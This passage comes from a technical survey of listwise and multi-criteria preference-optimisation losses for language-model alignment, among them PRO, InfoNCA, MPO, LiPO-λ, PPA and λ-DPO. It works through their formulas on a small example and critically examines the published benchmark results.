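Rafailov and colleagues derived the listwise loss but reported no experiments with it. Song, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested a similar loss in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (PRO). PRO uses the same repeated choice but scores each response by its average log-probability per token, without a reference policy. It also adds an SFT loss on the best response, whose weight grows with the length of the list.

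The researchers trained LLaMA-7B on Anthropic's dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, which come with two responses each. They then added a third response from Alpaca, a small instruction-tuned model, or from ChatGPT, and used a reward model to rank the three. A second reward model scored the results.

| Training data | SFT on best response | DPO | PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 48.8 | 52.8 | 55.4 |
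| Pairs plus an Alpaca response | 57.7 | 59.3 | 58.7 |
| Pairs plus a ChatGPT response | 63.8 | 64.1 | 68.0 |

PRO scores higher than DPO in two of the three settings, but one of those has only pairs, so a listwise loss has no additional ranking to use there. The ChatGPT responses raised PRO's score by 12.6 points and plain imitation's by 15, so most of the improvement from longer lists probably came from better text to imitate. When Song and colleagues removed every choice after the first from the loss, PRO's score fell by only 0.6 points with the Alpaca responses and 0.2 with the ChatGPT responses.

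The PRO experiments also used lists of up to five responses. Adding more ChatGPT responses kept raising scores, while adding more Alpaca responses helped little after the first. Variety also seemed to matter, since one response from Alpaca and one from a weaker model, Curie, worked better than two from Alpaca. These scores come from a reward model, and the human evidence is weaker. Annotators compared responses from a model trained with PRO on the original pairs against the dataset's preferred responses. PRO won 22.5 percent of the comparisons, lost 21.3 percent and tied the rest.

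### Labels with magnitudes and ties

A ranking does not record how far apart the responses are in quality. Liu, Qin and colleagues point out that the Plackett–Luce loss treats a list with scores of (0.99, 0.50, 0.01) the same as one with scores of (0.51, 0.50, 0.49). The loss also needs a strict order, so developers must break ties arbitrarily.

A softmax cross-entropy loss avoids both problems by turning the scores into a target distribution over the list. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, call their version InfoNCA. For scores $\psi_1,\dots,\psi_K$ and a temperature $\tau>0$, it is

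$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCA}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{K}q_i\log p_i,\qquad q_i=\frac{e^{\psi_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\psi_j/\tau}},\qquad p_i=\frac{e^{\hat r_\theta(x,y_i)}}{\sum_j e^{\hat r_\theta(x,y_j)}}.$$

If we draw one response from the optimal policy and the other $K-1$ from the reference policy, then shuffle them, the target for response $i$ is the probability that it came from the optimal policy. This probability is proportional to $\pi^*(y_i\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)$, and therefore to $e^{\psi_i/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the strength of the KL penalty. Training makes the implicit rewards reproduce these probabilities.

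With the helpfulness scores and $\tau=1$, the targets for the four drain responses are (0.38, 0.25, 0.23, 0.14). The current loss is 1.359 and its minimum is 1.328, the entropy of the target. At the minimum, the gap between any two responses' implicit rewards equals the gap between their scores divided by $\tau$, so responses with tied scores get equal implicit rewards. The target gap is 1.0 for the pair 1 over 4 and 0.1 for the pair 2 over 3, whereas IPO would assign both pairs a gap of 1/2 if each had one label. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the target puts all its probability on the best response, and the loss reduces to the first-choice term of the Plackett–Luce loss, which for two responses is the DPO loss.

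ListNet, a 2007 method for ranking documents, also uses softmax cross-entropy. In the form that Liu, Qin and colleagues test, each response's target is its score divided by the sum of the scores. The targets in the example become (0.48, 0.29, 0.24, 0), so training pushes response 4 down without limit. Adding a constant to every score changes these targets but not InfoNCA's. λ-DPO later uses the same cross-entropy with a target mixed from several criteria.

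Both versions need scores whose sizes are meaningful. If a reward model exaggerates the difference between two responses, the policy learns that exaggerated difference. PRO has an option that makes more limited use of the scores, scaling each comparison by the difference in reward. This changed its average result by less than half a point in either direction when the SFT term was present.

InfoNCA shares a fault with DPO, since it controls only gaps and every response in the list can lose probability. Chen and colleagues therefore proposed a second loss, NCA, that sets a target for each response separately:

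$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCA}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[q_i\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_i)\big)+\frac1K\log\sigma\big(-\hat r_\theta(x,y_i)\big)\Big].$$

The first term raises the implicit reward and the second lowers it. They balance when the implicit reward is $\log(Kq_i)$, which is 0.41, 0.01, −0.09 and −0.59 for the four responses. The best response has a share of at least $1/K$, so its target is never negative and the loss does not push its probability below that under the reference policy.

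GPT-4 rated answers from 7-billion-parameter Mistral models on the ten-point MT-Bench benchmark, after training on data with four scored responses per prompt. InfoNCA scored 7.63 and NCA 7.52, against 7.34 for DPO on one pair per prompt and 7.38 for DPO on all six pairs. In direct comparisons with one-pair DPO, however, the win rates were 59.4 percent for NCA, 58.1 percent for DPO on three pairs and 56.9 percent for InfoNCA. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the additional responses rather than their exact scores. In the broader comparison by Liu, Qin and colleagues, listwise DPO was no better than DPO on all pairs, and the softmax loss was clearly worse.

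### Sets of good and bad responses

Sometimes a judge can sort responses into good and bad but has no reliable order within each set. Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Preference Optimization* (MPO), designed a loss for this case. The "multi-preference" in the name refers to several responses, and the method has no separate criteria or judges. With $G$ for the set of good responses and $p_i$ for the same softmax shares as above, the loss is

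$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MPO}}=-\log\sum_{i\in G}p_i.$$

This loss is the negative log-probability that a judge's first choice is one of the good responses. If the judge gives scores, MPO counts a response as good when it scores above the average for its prompt. The average helpfulness score of the drain responses is 0.525, so responses 1 and 2 are good and responses 3 and 4 are bad. The probability that the first choice is good is 0.595, so the loss is 0.52. With one good and one bad response, the loss is the same as DPO's.

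Because the loss adds up the good responses, a high implicit reward for one of them can make the loss small even if the others don't improve. If the implicit reward of response 2 rose to 5 and the others stayed the same, the loss would fall to 0.01. Like DPO, MPO has no finite target, and Gupta and colleagues prove that its loss drives the probability of bad responses towards zero.

A weighted version adds a bonus to each response's term in the softmax, proportional to the distance between the response's score and the average. This gives more influence to responses with extreme scores, whether high or low. *CARMO* (2024) describes a method with the same components, called SWEPO (simultaneous weighted preference optimization).

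Mult-DPO takes a stricter view of what a good set means. Zhu, Steck and colleagues (2026), in *Mult-DPO*, start from the requirement that every good response should rank above every bad one. Under Plackett–Luce, the probability of this event is a sum over all possible orders of the good responses. Two good responses have two orders, but ten have more than 3.6 million. Zhu and colleagues replace the sum with a simpler event, in which $k$ independent draws from the softmax shares produce each of the $k$ good responses exactly once:

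$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Mult-DPO}}=-\log\Big(k!\prod_{i\in G}p_i\Big).$$

In the example, the exact probability is 0.25 and the approximation is 0.18, which gives losses of 1.39 and 1.74. The researchers prove that their loss is never below the exact loss. The difference is at most $(k-1)\log(1+A/B)$, where $A$ and $B$ are the sums of $e^{\hat r_\theta}$ over the good and the bad responses. This bound loosens as training succeeds and $A$ grows relative to $B$, so they suggest choosing bad responses that are still likely under the current policy.

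Apart from a constant, Mult-DPO is $k$ times the softmax loss with a target divided equally among the good responses. It multiplies the good responses' shares, whereas MPO adds them, so the loss is high if any good response has a very small share. If only response 2's score changed, rising to 5, the loss would increase from 1.74 to 4.24.

The table shows how strongly each loss pushes each implicit reward up or down in the next training step, starting from the current implicit rewards. The criterion is helpfulness, with $\tau=1$ for InfoNCA and a bonus weight of 1 for weighted MPO.

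| Loss | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listwise DPO | +0.73 | +0.23 | −0.17 | −0.79 |
| InfoNCA | +0.11 | −0.07 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| MPO | +0.18 | +0.22 | −0.24 | −0.16 |
| Weighted MPO | +0.22 | +0.18 | −0.19 | −0.21 |
| Mult-DPO | +0.46 | +0.35 | −0.48 | −0.32 |

InfoNCA lowers response 2, although it is the second most helpful, because the policy's rating of it is already too high relative to its score. MPO raises response 2 more than response 1 because response 2 has the larger share of the good set. The bonus and Mult-DPO both reverse this.

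### Evidence for the set losses

Gupta and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B base models on UltraFeedback. The scores below are win rates in percent. AlpacaEval 2 corrects for answer length, and Arena-Hard uses harder prompts.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, Mistral | AlpacaEval 2, Llama | Arena-Hard, Mistral | Arena-Hard, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 16.6 | 16.9 | 12.7 | 18.5 |
| InfoNCA | 14.8 | 15.9 | 9.7 | 14.8 |
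| MPO, one good response | 15.2 | 17.3 | 10.1 | 15.9 |
| MPO | 18.4 | 18.4 | 13.2 | 18.4 |
| Weighted MPO | 20.3 | 20.1 | 12.8 | 18.5 |

Weighted MPO beats DPO by more than three points on AlpacaEval 2 but by almost nothing on Arena-Hard. The lead on AlpacaEval 2 is larger for a Llama instruct model trained on its own responses, where MPO scores 49.0 and DPO 40.3. But the DPO figure comes from the SimPO paper, so differences in the training data may explain part of this lead.

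Two other tests are fairer to DPO. MPO processes more responses per prompt and each step takes longer, but it still beat DPO on Mistral when both methods had the same training time. It also did better when trained on a quarter of the prompts than DPO did when trained on half. It is less clear whether several good responses are necessary. MPO with only one good response did worse than the full version, but Zhao and colleagues found that DPO on one good response against many bad ones did about as well as DPO on all pairs.

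The Mult-DPO experiments concern recommendation, with a language model reading a user's history or a conversation and generating the title of a film or book. On MovieLens, films the user rated 5 count as good and randomly chosen unrated films count as bad, although the user might have liked some of them. On Reddit, the good set merges suggestions from several people in one conversation, without recording who suggested what. The scores are NDCG@5, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when good items appear near the top of the first five. All results are for a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters.

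| Method | Goodreads | MovieLens | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only (BigRec) | 0.111 | 0.075 | 0.123 |
| DPO | 0.087 | 0.056 | 0.092 |
| One good item against many bad (S-DPO) | 0.118 | 0.063 | 0.104 |
| DPO on all good–bad pairs | 0.125 | 0.067 | 0.115 |
| Mult-DPO | 0.129 | 0.075 | 0.137 |

Most of the improvement over DPO comes from using more items, since DPO on all good–bad pairs already gains between 0.011 and 0.038. The further gain from Mult-DPO is clear on Reddit, but on Goodreads it is only 0.004, with standard errors of 0.002 to 0.0035. Mult-DPO barely beats plain SFT on MovieLens. Titles are short compared with the prompts, so scoring many of them adds little computation, though long written answers would add more.

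Zhu and colleagues also extended the loss to several levels of quality. The extended loss first contrasts the top level with everything below, then removes that level and repeats. It is the same as listwise DPO when each level has one response, and the same as Mult-DPO when there are two levels, so it can represent both an order and ties. On MovieLens, NDCG@5 for a 0.5-billion-parameter model rose from 0.065 to 0.073 with four levels based on the ratings.

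## Weighting pairs by their effect on the ranking

Training with DPO on all pairs in a list gives every pair equal weight, even a near-tie. Search engine researchers faced the same problem in the 2000s, and Liu and colleagues adapted one of their solutions in *LiPO*. The LiPO-λ loss weights each pair by how much it matters to the ranking as a whole. This λ is unrelated to the preference vector λ that later methods use to weight criteria.

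### Learning-to-rank and its metric

Learning-to-rank is the branch of machine learning that trains models to score documents for a search query, so that a search engine can show the highest-scoring ones first. In alignment, the prompt replaces the query, the responses replace the documents, and the implicit reward is the score. With these substitutions, DPO on all pairs has the same form as RankNet (2005), and listwise DPO, which uses the Plackett–Luce model, has the same form as ListMLE (2008).

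A common way to measure the quality of a ranking is discounted cumulative gain (DCG). If response $i$ has a label $\psi_i$ between 0 and 1 and the model ranks it in position $n_i$, then

$$\text{DCG}=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{2^{\psi_i}-1}{\log_2(1+n_i)}.$$

The numerator is the gain, which grows with the quality of the response. Dividing it by the logarithm discounts responses further down the list. The first position has a weight of 1, the second 0.63, the third 0.5 and the fourth 0.43.

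With the helpfulness scores as labels, the gains of the four drain responses are 1, 0.516, 0.414 and 0. The current implicit rewards (0.1, 0.3, 0.0, −0.4) put the responses in the order 2, 1, 3, 4, which has a DCG of 1.354. The correct order has a DCG of 1.533. The normalised DCG (NDCG) is the first DCG divided by the second, so it is 0.88 here and 1 for a perfect ranking.

DCG cannot serve as a loss directly, because it changes only when the order of the responses changes. If the implicit reward of response 1 rises from 0.1 to 0.29, DCG stays at 1.354. Once the reward passes 0.3, DCG jumps to 1.533. Between jumps the gradient is zero, so it would provide no training signal.

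### The lambda weight

LambdaRank, from 2006, gets around this by keeping the smooth pairwise loss and multiplying each pair by the amount DCG would change if the two items swapped places. A later framework, LambdaLoss (2018), supplied a theoretical justification. LiPO-λ applies the same idea to each prompt in four steps:

1. Compute the implicit reward of every response.
2. Rank the responses by implicit reward, from highest to lowest.
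3. For each pair with different labels, multiply the difference in gain by the difference in discount.
4. Multiply each pair's DPO loss by this weight and add up the results.

In symbols, the weight and the loss are

$$w_{ij}=\big|2^{\psi_i}-2^{\psi_j}\big|\cdot\Big|\frac{1}{\log_2(1+n_i)}-\frac{1}{\log_2(1+n_j)}\Big|,$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LiPO-}\lambda}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{\psi_i>\psi_j}w_{ij}\,\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_i)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_j)\big)\Big].$$

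Changing the base of the logarithm multiplies all the weights by the same constant. The table shows the weights for the drain example. Its last column shows what the weights would be if the policy ranked the responses in the correct order.

| Pair | Gain difference | Discount difference | Current weight | Weight in the correct order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.484 | 0.369 | 0.179 | 0.179 |
| 1–3 | 0.586 | 0.131 | 0.077 | 0.293 |
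| 1–4 | 1.000 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.569 |
| 2–3 | 0.102 | 0.500 | 0.051 | 0.013 |
| 2–4 | 0.516 | 0.569 | 0.294 | 0.103 |
| 3–4 | 0.414 | 0.069 | 0.029 | 0.029 |

The pair 2–4 has the largest weight because the policy ranks response 2 first and response 4 last, so swapping them would lower DCG the most. Responses 1 and 4 differ more in gain but are closer together in the ranking. The pair 1–2 is the only one the policy ranks in the wrong order, and swapping it would raise DCG by 0.179, which is the pair's weight. Responses 2 and 3 are nearly tied, so their pair has a weight of only 0.051.

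The size of each update also depends on the sigmoid factor in DPO's gradient, which is larger for pairs in the wrong order. Multiplying this factor by the pair's weight gives 0.098 for the pair 1–2, 0.097 for 2–4 and 0.076 for 1–4, but only 0.012 for 3–4. Under DPO on all pairs without the weights, 3–4 would get a slightly larger update than 1–4.

The weights depend on the policy's current ranking, so they change during training. Once the policy puts response 1 first, the weight of 1–4 almost triples and that of 2–4 falls by about two thirds. Fixed weights would not reflect what the policy currently gets wrong. *SEER* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses fixed weights to train a model that extracts evidence from retrieved documents. It takes the ranks from the labels and multiplies the difference in score by the difference in reciprocal rank. In the drain example, this would give the pair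 1–4 a weight of 0.75 and the pair 1–2 a weight of 0.20 throughout training. Liu and colleagues cite earlier ranking research to support the advantage of following the current order, but their experiments do not include fixed ranks.

LiPO-λ uses the size of the labels only to weight the pairs. Unlike in InfoNCA, the labels don't set a target for the gap, so each pair's loss keeps falling as its gap grows. With only two responses, the ranking doesn't affect the weight, because swapping them always changes the discount by 0.37. The loss is then DPO's multiplied by 0.37 times the difference in gain.

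### Seven losses on the same lists

Liu and colleagues tested LiPO-λ on Reddit post summaries (TL;DR) and Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues (AnthropicHH). The policy was T5-large, a 770-million-parameter model that was already old by the work's release in early 2024. For each prompt, they sampled eight responses from the supervised fine-tuned policy. They compared every pair using a reward model based on the 11-billion-parameter T5-XXL, then labeled each response with its average probability of beating the others.

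The table gives win rates in percent against the dataset's reference text. The proxy judge is the T5-XXL reward model, and the other judge is PaLM 2, a larger language model. The 95 percent confidence intervals extend about one point on either side.

| Loss | Reddit, proxy | Reddit, PaLM 2 | AnthropicHH, proxy | AnthropicHH, PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise squared error | 49.4 | 39.9 | 57.6 | 22.0 |
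| Pointwise sigmoid | 64.1 | 49.3 | 71.4 | 25.7 |
| Softmax | 75.4 | 58.6 | 73.2 | 28.9 |
| SLiC | 87.2 | 67.2 | 89.7 | 42.1 |
| DPO on all pairs | 88.5 | 67.1 | 91.1 | 44.8 |
| Listwise DPO | 88.3 | 67.1 | 90.6 | 43.3 |
| LiPO-λ | 90.6 | 68.3 | 92.6 | 47.9 |

The two pointwise losses fit each response separately. Squared error, for instance, pulls every implicit reward towards its label. Because the labels are positive, this raises the probability of even the worst response, which may explain the poor results. Liu and colleagues think the softmax loss did badly because it suits lists with only a few relevant items, such as clicked search results, whereas most of the eight sampled responses are plausible. SLiC, a pairwise loss that stops widening a pair's gap once it reaches 1, did about as well as DPO.

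LiPO-λ has the highest score in every column, but the proxy scores are weak evidence. The proxy judge also labelled the training data, and the researchers used it to choose the best checkpoint from each run. Its preferences matched human ones on only 73 percent of held-out summary pairs and 70 percent of held-out dialogue pairs. PaLM 2 is a more independent judge, and its scores put LiPO-λ ahead of DPO by a clear 3.1 points on AnthropicHH but only 1.2 points on Reddit, where the confidence intervals overlap.

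The difference was much larger in the human evaluation. For each example, three Amazon Mechanical Turk workers compared the outputs of DPO, listwise DPO and LiPO-λ side by side. On Reddit, the majority chose LiPO-λ in 40 percent of cases, DPO in 19 percent and listwise DPO in 16 percent. These numbers aren't directly comparable with PaLM 2's 68.3 and 67.1 percent, since PaLM 2 compared each summary with the reference text. A small improvement can decide many close choices between models while adding few wins over the reference. The workers' average quality ratings were also close, at 3.80 out of 5 for LiPO-λ and 3.63 for DPO.

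Human raters preferred LiPO-λ by smaller margins in the other tests. They chose it over DPO by 27 percent to 20 percent on AnthropicHH, and by 27 percent to 25 percent on Reddit with T5-XXL as the policy. Liu and colleagues report no error bars for these ratings, so it's hard to say whether the advantage holds in larger models.

In ablations, most of the losses improved when the list grew beyond two responses, but only LiPO-λ kept improving reliably as lists got longer. Replacing the gain difference, the discount difference or both with a constant gave worse results than the full weight on both datasets. The benefit of the discount is a little surprising, because people read search results from the top down but usually see only one response from a language model.

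Liu and colleagues also trained on OpenAssistant, a dataset in which people had ranked the responses. They kept the prompts with exactly three responses, which left 2,600 for training and 155 for validation. The labels come only from the ranks, so they are 0.83, 0.50 and 0.17 for every prompt. With PaLM 2 as the judge, LiPO-λ had a win rate of 27.1 percent, compared with 25.5 percent for DPO and 23.5 percent for listwise DPO. On 155 prompts, the lead over DPO is two and a half wins, counting a tie as half a win.

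### Optimising the metric directly

Another way to use DCG is to replace its jumps with a smooth curve, as *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments* (Zhao, Wang and Yin, 2025) does for NDCG. Permutative Preference Alignment (PPA) is the final form of the method first called Ordinal Preference Optimization, and it uses the same dataset of eight responses per prompt.

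PPA replaces exact sorting with a table of probabilities. For $K$ responses with implicit rewards $s_1,\dots,s_K$, row $i$ of the table contains the probability that each response $j$ belongs in position $i$:

$$\hat P_{ij}\propto\exp\!\Big(\frac{(K+1-2i)\,s_j-\sum_{m}|s_j-s_m|}{\tau}\Big).$$

As the temperature $\tau$ approaches zero, the table becomes an exact sort. At $\tau=1$, the setting Zhao and colleagues use, response 2 ranks first in the drain example with probability 0.40, response 1 with 0.33, response 3 with 0.24 and response 4 with 0.03.

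Each row sums to one, but the columns may not. Response 1 has a column total of 1.17 and response 4 only 0.77, so response 1 would count too much. PPA therefore rescales the rows and columns in turn until each sums to one, which is called Sinkhorn scaling. It then uses the probabilities to calculate the expected gain in each position, applies the discounts and normalises the total. The result for the example is 0.86, close to the true NDCG of 0.88. Unlike the true NDCG, it changes smoothly with every implicit reward, and training maximises it.

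Zhao and colleagues compared PPA with other losses on three models. The scores below are average win rates in percent against the model before preference training. The average covers two reward models as judges, the AlpacaEval benchmark and either MT-Bench or, for Llama, Arena-Hard.

| Method | Qwen2 0.5B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 58.68 | 78.25 | 67.16 |
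| SLiC | 59.69 | 79.28 | 66.81 |
| Listwise DPO | 58.24 | 79.35 | 65.56 |
| LiPO-λ | 58.84 | 80.71 | 66.15 |
| PPA | 60.17 | 80.85 | 67.85 |

PPA has the highest average on all three models, but its lead over LiPO-λ on Mistral is only 0.14 points. On Llama, DPO trained on all pairs beat it on Arena-Hard, 61.6 to 60.2. In an appendix, RankNet, an unweighted pairwise loss, beat PPA on Mistral according to both reward models and lost narrowly on AlpacaEval. One of these reward models had labelled the training data, so the comparison has the same weakness as the proxy scores for LiPO-λ.

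The table is also an outside test of the lambda weights. Compared with DPO on all pairs, they raised the average on Mistral, barely changed it on Qwen2 and lowered it on Llama. Using more responses had a larger effect than the weights did. On Mistral, DPO on only the best and worst responses averaged 67.38, almost 11 points less than DPO on all pairs. But training on eight responses took about three and a half times as long as training on two.

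Human raters preferred PPA to the model before preference training in 68 percent of comparisons, to DPO in 55 percent and to LiPO-λ in 54 percent. If the study's 300 comparisons were split evenly among the three pairings, each result has a standard error of about five points, so the preferences over DPO and LiPO-λ could be due to chance.

Other experiments make it doubtful that PPA works because it optimises NDCG. Lowering the temperature brings the smooth metric closer to NDCG itself, but it made the trained models worse. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a close approximation inherits NDCG's flat stretches and sudden jumps, and that it forces a strict order on good responses with similar labels. Replacing the exponential gain with the plain label changed the win rates by less than a percentage point, which is unsurprising because $2^{\psi}-1$ is almost a straight line between 0 and 1. Removing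 the Sinkhorn scaling had a much larger effect, lowering the win rate according to one reward model from 64.3 to 57.3 percent.

Zhao and colleagues also found that PPA corrects more of the reference policy's mistakes than DPO or LiPO-λ does. A mistake here is a pair in which the reference policy gives the worse response a higher probability. They offer a proof that methods based on NDCG should correct more mistakes than DPO, but it has a gap. It assumes that these methods shift a pair's log odds by a smaller and more consistent amount than DPO does, but a shift corrects a mistake only if it is larger than the original error. Suppose the reference policy's log odds have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A shift with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05 corrects about 8 percent of the mistakes, while a shift with a mean and standard deviation of 1 corrects about 58 percent.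 These values fit the proof's assumptions, so the measured advantage still needs an explanation.

In *Optimizing Preference Alignment with Differentiable NDCG Ranking*, Zhou, Wang and Yu (2024) smooth the same metric differently. Their method, Direct Ranking Preference Optimization (DRPO), sorts responses by repeatedly comparing neighbours and partly swapping them, which keeps every row and column of the permutation matrix summing to one without Sinkhorn scaling. Like PRO, DRPO scores responses by average log-probability per token, without a reference policy, but it adjusts these scores in favour of lower-ranked responses. A better response therefore has to lead by a margin that grows with the distance between their correct ranks, whereas SimPO uses the same margin for every pair.

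### One correct order

LiPO-λ and PPA both need a single label for each response, and these labels define one correct order for each prompt. If developers average the helpfulness and safety scores of the drain responses, the labels become 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, so responses 1, 3 and 4 are tied. LiPO-λ drops the tied pairs from its loss, including the pair 1–4, on which the two criteria disagree most. Averaging the judgments of two annotator groups has the same effect. A response that half the people love and half reject gets the same label as one that everybody finds mediocre, so both losses treat them as equally good.

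## Combining several criteria in an offline loss

LiPO-λ and the other ranking losses leave the trade-off between criteria to whoever prepares the labels. In *Multi-Preference Lambda-weighted Listwise DPO for Small-Scale Model Alignment*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) move that trade-off into the loss. Their method, λ-DPO, keeps a separate target for each criterion and mixes them using a preference vector $\lambda$, whose weights are non-negative and sum to one. They claim that users can change $\lambda$ after training to get a different balance from the same model. The loss does combine criteria, but nothing in the published method would give users this control. Several other methods do provide it, with different drawbacks.

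### The λ-DPO loss

λ-DPO starts from the softmax cross-entropy that Chen and colleagues call InfoNCA. The policy's distribution over the $K$ responses in a list, written $P_\theta(y_i\mid x)$ here, is again the softmax of their implicit rewards. InfoNCA has a single target distribution, while λ-DPO has one for each of $m$ criteria. The target $p^{(k)}$ for criterion $k$ is the softmax, at temperature $\tau$, of the scores $\psi_i^{(k)}$ that the responses received on that criterion. λ-DPO then averages these targets, with $\lambda$ as the weights:

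$$p^{\lambda}(y_i\mid x)=\sum_{k=1}^{m}\lambda_k\,p^{(k)}(y_i\mid x).$$

The loss is the cross-entropy between the mixture and the policy's distribution:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\lambda\text{-DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\lambda}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{K}p^{\lambda}(y_i\mid x)\,\log P_\theta(y_i\mid x)\Big].$$

The expectation is over both the prompts and $\lambda$ because developers can either fix the weights or draw new ones at random for each prompt. When all the weight in $\lambda$ is on one criterion, the loss is InfoNCA. The paper's formula has no temperature, which is equivalent to setting $\tau=1$.

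Differentiating $\log P_\theta$ gives the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\lambda\text{-DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\lambda}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big(p^{\lambda}(y_i\mid x)-P_\theta(y_i\mid x)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)\Big].$$

Training raises the probability of a response when its target share is larger than its current share and lowers it when the target share is smaller. Sun and colleagues leave out of their gradient the factor $\beta$, which comes from the definition of the implicit reward. Training software normally computes gradients from the loss itself, so the slip probably did not affect their experiments.

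In the drain example, a temperature of 0.25 turns the helpfulness scores into the target (0.738, 0.149, 0.100, 0.014) and the safety scores into (0.014, 0.149, 0.100, 0.738). Weighting them equally gives the mixture (0.376, 0.149, 0.100, 0.376). The policy's current shares are (0.268, 0.327, 0.242, 0.162), so the loss is 1.485, compared with a minimum of 1.249. The next training step pushes the four implicit rewards by +0.11, −0.18, −0.14 and +0.21. It therefore favours the instructions without warnings and the refusal, and pushes down the two answers that do reasonably well on both criteria.

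### Linear and logarithmic pooling of criteria

This happens because $p^\lambda$ is a linear pool, an arithmetic average of distributions. A logarithmic pool of the same targets would favour the compromise. Multiplying powers of softmax distributions adds up their exponents, so the logarithmic pool equals the softmax of the weighted average score:

$$\prod_{k=1}^{m}p^{(k)}(y_i\mid x)^{\lambda_k}\;\propto\;\exp\!\Big(\frac1\tau\sum_{k=1}^{m}\lambda_k\,\psi_i^{(k)}\Big).$$

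Researchers call a weighted sum of rewards "linear scalarisation", but it corresponds to a logarithmic pool of distributions rather than a linear one. The table compares the two pools at three settings of the weights.

| Weights (helpfulness, safety) | Pool | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | either | 0.738 | 0.149 | 0.100 | 0.014 |
| (0.75, 0.25) | linear | 0.557 | 0.149 | 0.100 | 0.195 |
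| (0.75, 0.25) | logarithmic | 0.487 | 0.267 | 0.179 | 0.066 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | linear | 0.376 | 0.149 | 0.100 | 0.376 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | logarithmic | 0.223 | 0.332 | 0.223 | 0.223 |

Response 2 scores 0.6 on both criteria, so its share in the linear pool is 0.149 whatever the weights are. No choice of $\lambda$ gives it the largest share, although it has the highest average score. At temperatures above about 1.2, however, the targets are so flat that response 2 has a slightly larger share than the others in the linear pool with equal weights. In the logarithmic pool with equal weights, it has the largest share at every temperature.

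In the linear pool, adding a response to the list can also reverse the order of two others. With only responses 2 and 4 in the list, the equal linear mixture gives response 2 a share of 0.54. Adding response 1 reverses their order, with 0.17 for response 2 and 0.42 for response 4. The helpfulness target assigns more probability to response 2 than to response 4, but when response 1 is added, it takes most of that target's probability and leaves little difference between the other two. The safety target still puts most of its probability on response 4. In the logarithmic pool, the ratio between the probabilities of responses 2 and 4 stays the same whatever else is in the list.

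The right pool depends on what the weights mean. Suppose half of all users care only about helpfulness, the other half care only about safety, and each user picks a favourite from the list. The linear pool then predicts how often they pick each response. If every user wants answers that are both helpful and safe, the weights describe a trade-off within one person, and the logarithmic pool fits better. Sun and colleagues describe $\lambda$ as a way to balance goals such as helpfulness and honesty, which is the second case, but their loss uses the linear pool.

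The choice of pool has large effects when $\beta$ is small. At the minimum of the loss, the gap in implicit reward between responses 1 and 2 is the logarithm of the ratio of their targets, which is 0.93 for the equal linear pool and −0.4 for the logarithmic one. At $\beta=0.1$, the odds of response 1 against response 2 rise about ten-thousandfold with the linear pool and fall by a factor of 55 with the logarithmic pool.

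### Tests on small models

Sun and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback, which rates each response separately for helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. They describe the dataset as human feedback, although an AI model produced the ratings. Their main tests used Llama 3.2 1B Instruct and Qwen 1.8B Chat. They first ran supervised fine-tuning on both models with UltraChat, a set of dialogues, and then five epochs of preference training at $\beta=0.1$. They trained only low-rank adapters, small matrices added to the frozen model, so the 1B model needed about 20 gigabytes of GPU memory.

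They measured accuracy on six benchmarks covering academic knowledge, science questions, commonsense reasoning, resistance to common falsehoods, pronoun resolution and arithmetic word problems. The table gives averages in percent. The last column leaves out the arithmetic benchmark, GSM8K.

| Method | Llama 1B, all six | Qwen 1.8B, all six | Qwen 1.8B, without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 45.0 | 34.8 | 41.6 |
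| SimPO | 44.6 | 35.9 | 42.9 |
| DPO | 44.4 | 35.0 | 41.8 |
| λ-DPO | 46.1 | 37.7 | 42.2 |

On Qwen, λ-DPO owes nearly all of its lead to GSM8K, where it scores 15.5 percent and the other three methods score less than 1 percent. Scores that low may mean that the models didn't answer in the format the test expects, rather than that they couldn't do the arithmetic. Without GSM8K, λ-DPO is behind SimPO and 0.4 points ahead of DPO. On Llama, λ-DPO beats DPO on all six benchmarks, but several of the gains are tiny. The 1.8-point gain on the pronoun benchmark is five questions out of 273. The paper reports no error bars or repeated runs, so it's hard to know how much of the difference is noise.

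An ablation helps to separate the effect of mixing criteria from that of using scored lists. The researchers trained four more Llama 1B models, each on the target for a single criterion. These models averaged between 45.4 and 46.0 percent, compared with 46.1 percent for the equally weighted mix. The mix therefore scored 0.4 points above the average single-criterion model and 0.1 points above the best one. The single-criterion models were already 1.3 points ahead of DPO on average, so most of the improvement over DPO does not come from combining criteria.

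The improvement could come from having more responses per prompt, from targets that record how much better one response is, or from both. Telling these apart would have required a baseline that uses the whole list, such as DPO on all pairs or listwise DPO, but all three baselines are pairwise. The number of responses is a plausible explanation, given earlier experiments with longer lists and the fact that DPO itself often improves when trained on all the pairs.

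The advantage also seems to shrink as models get larger. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, λ-DPO improved on DPO by only about 0.3 percent. Sun and colleagues suggest that preference training has a stronger relative effect on models with limited capacity.

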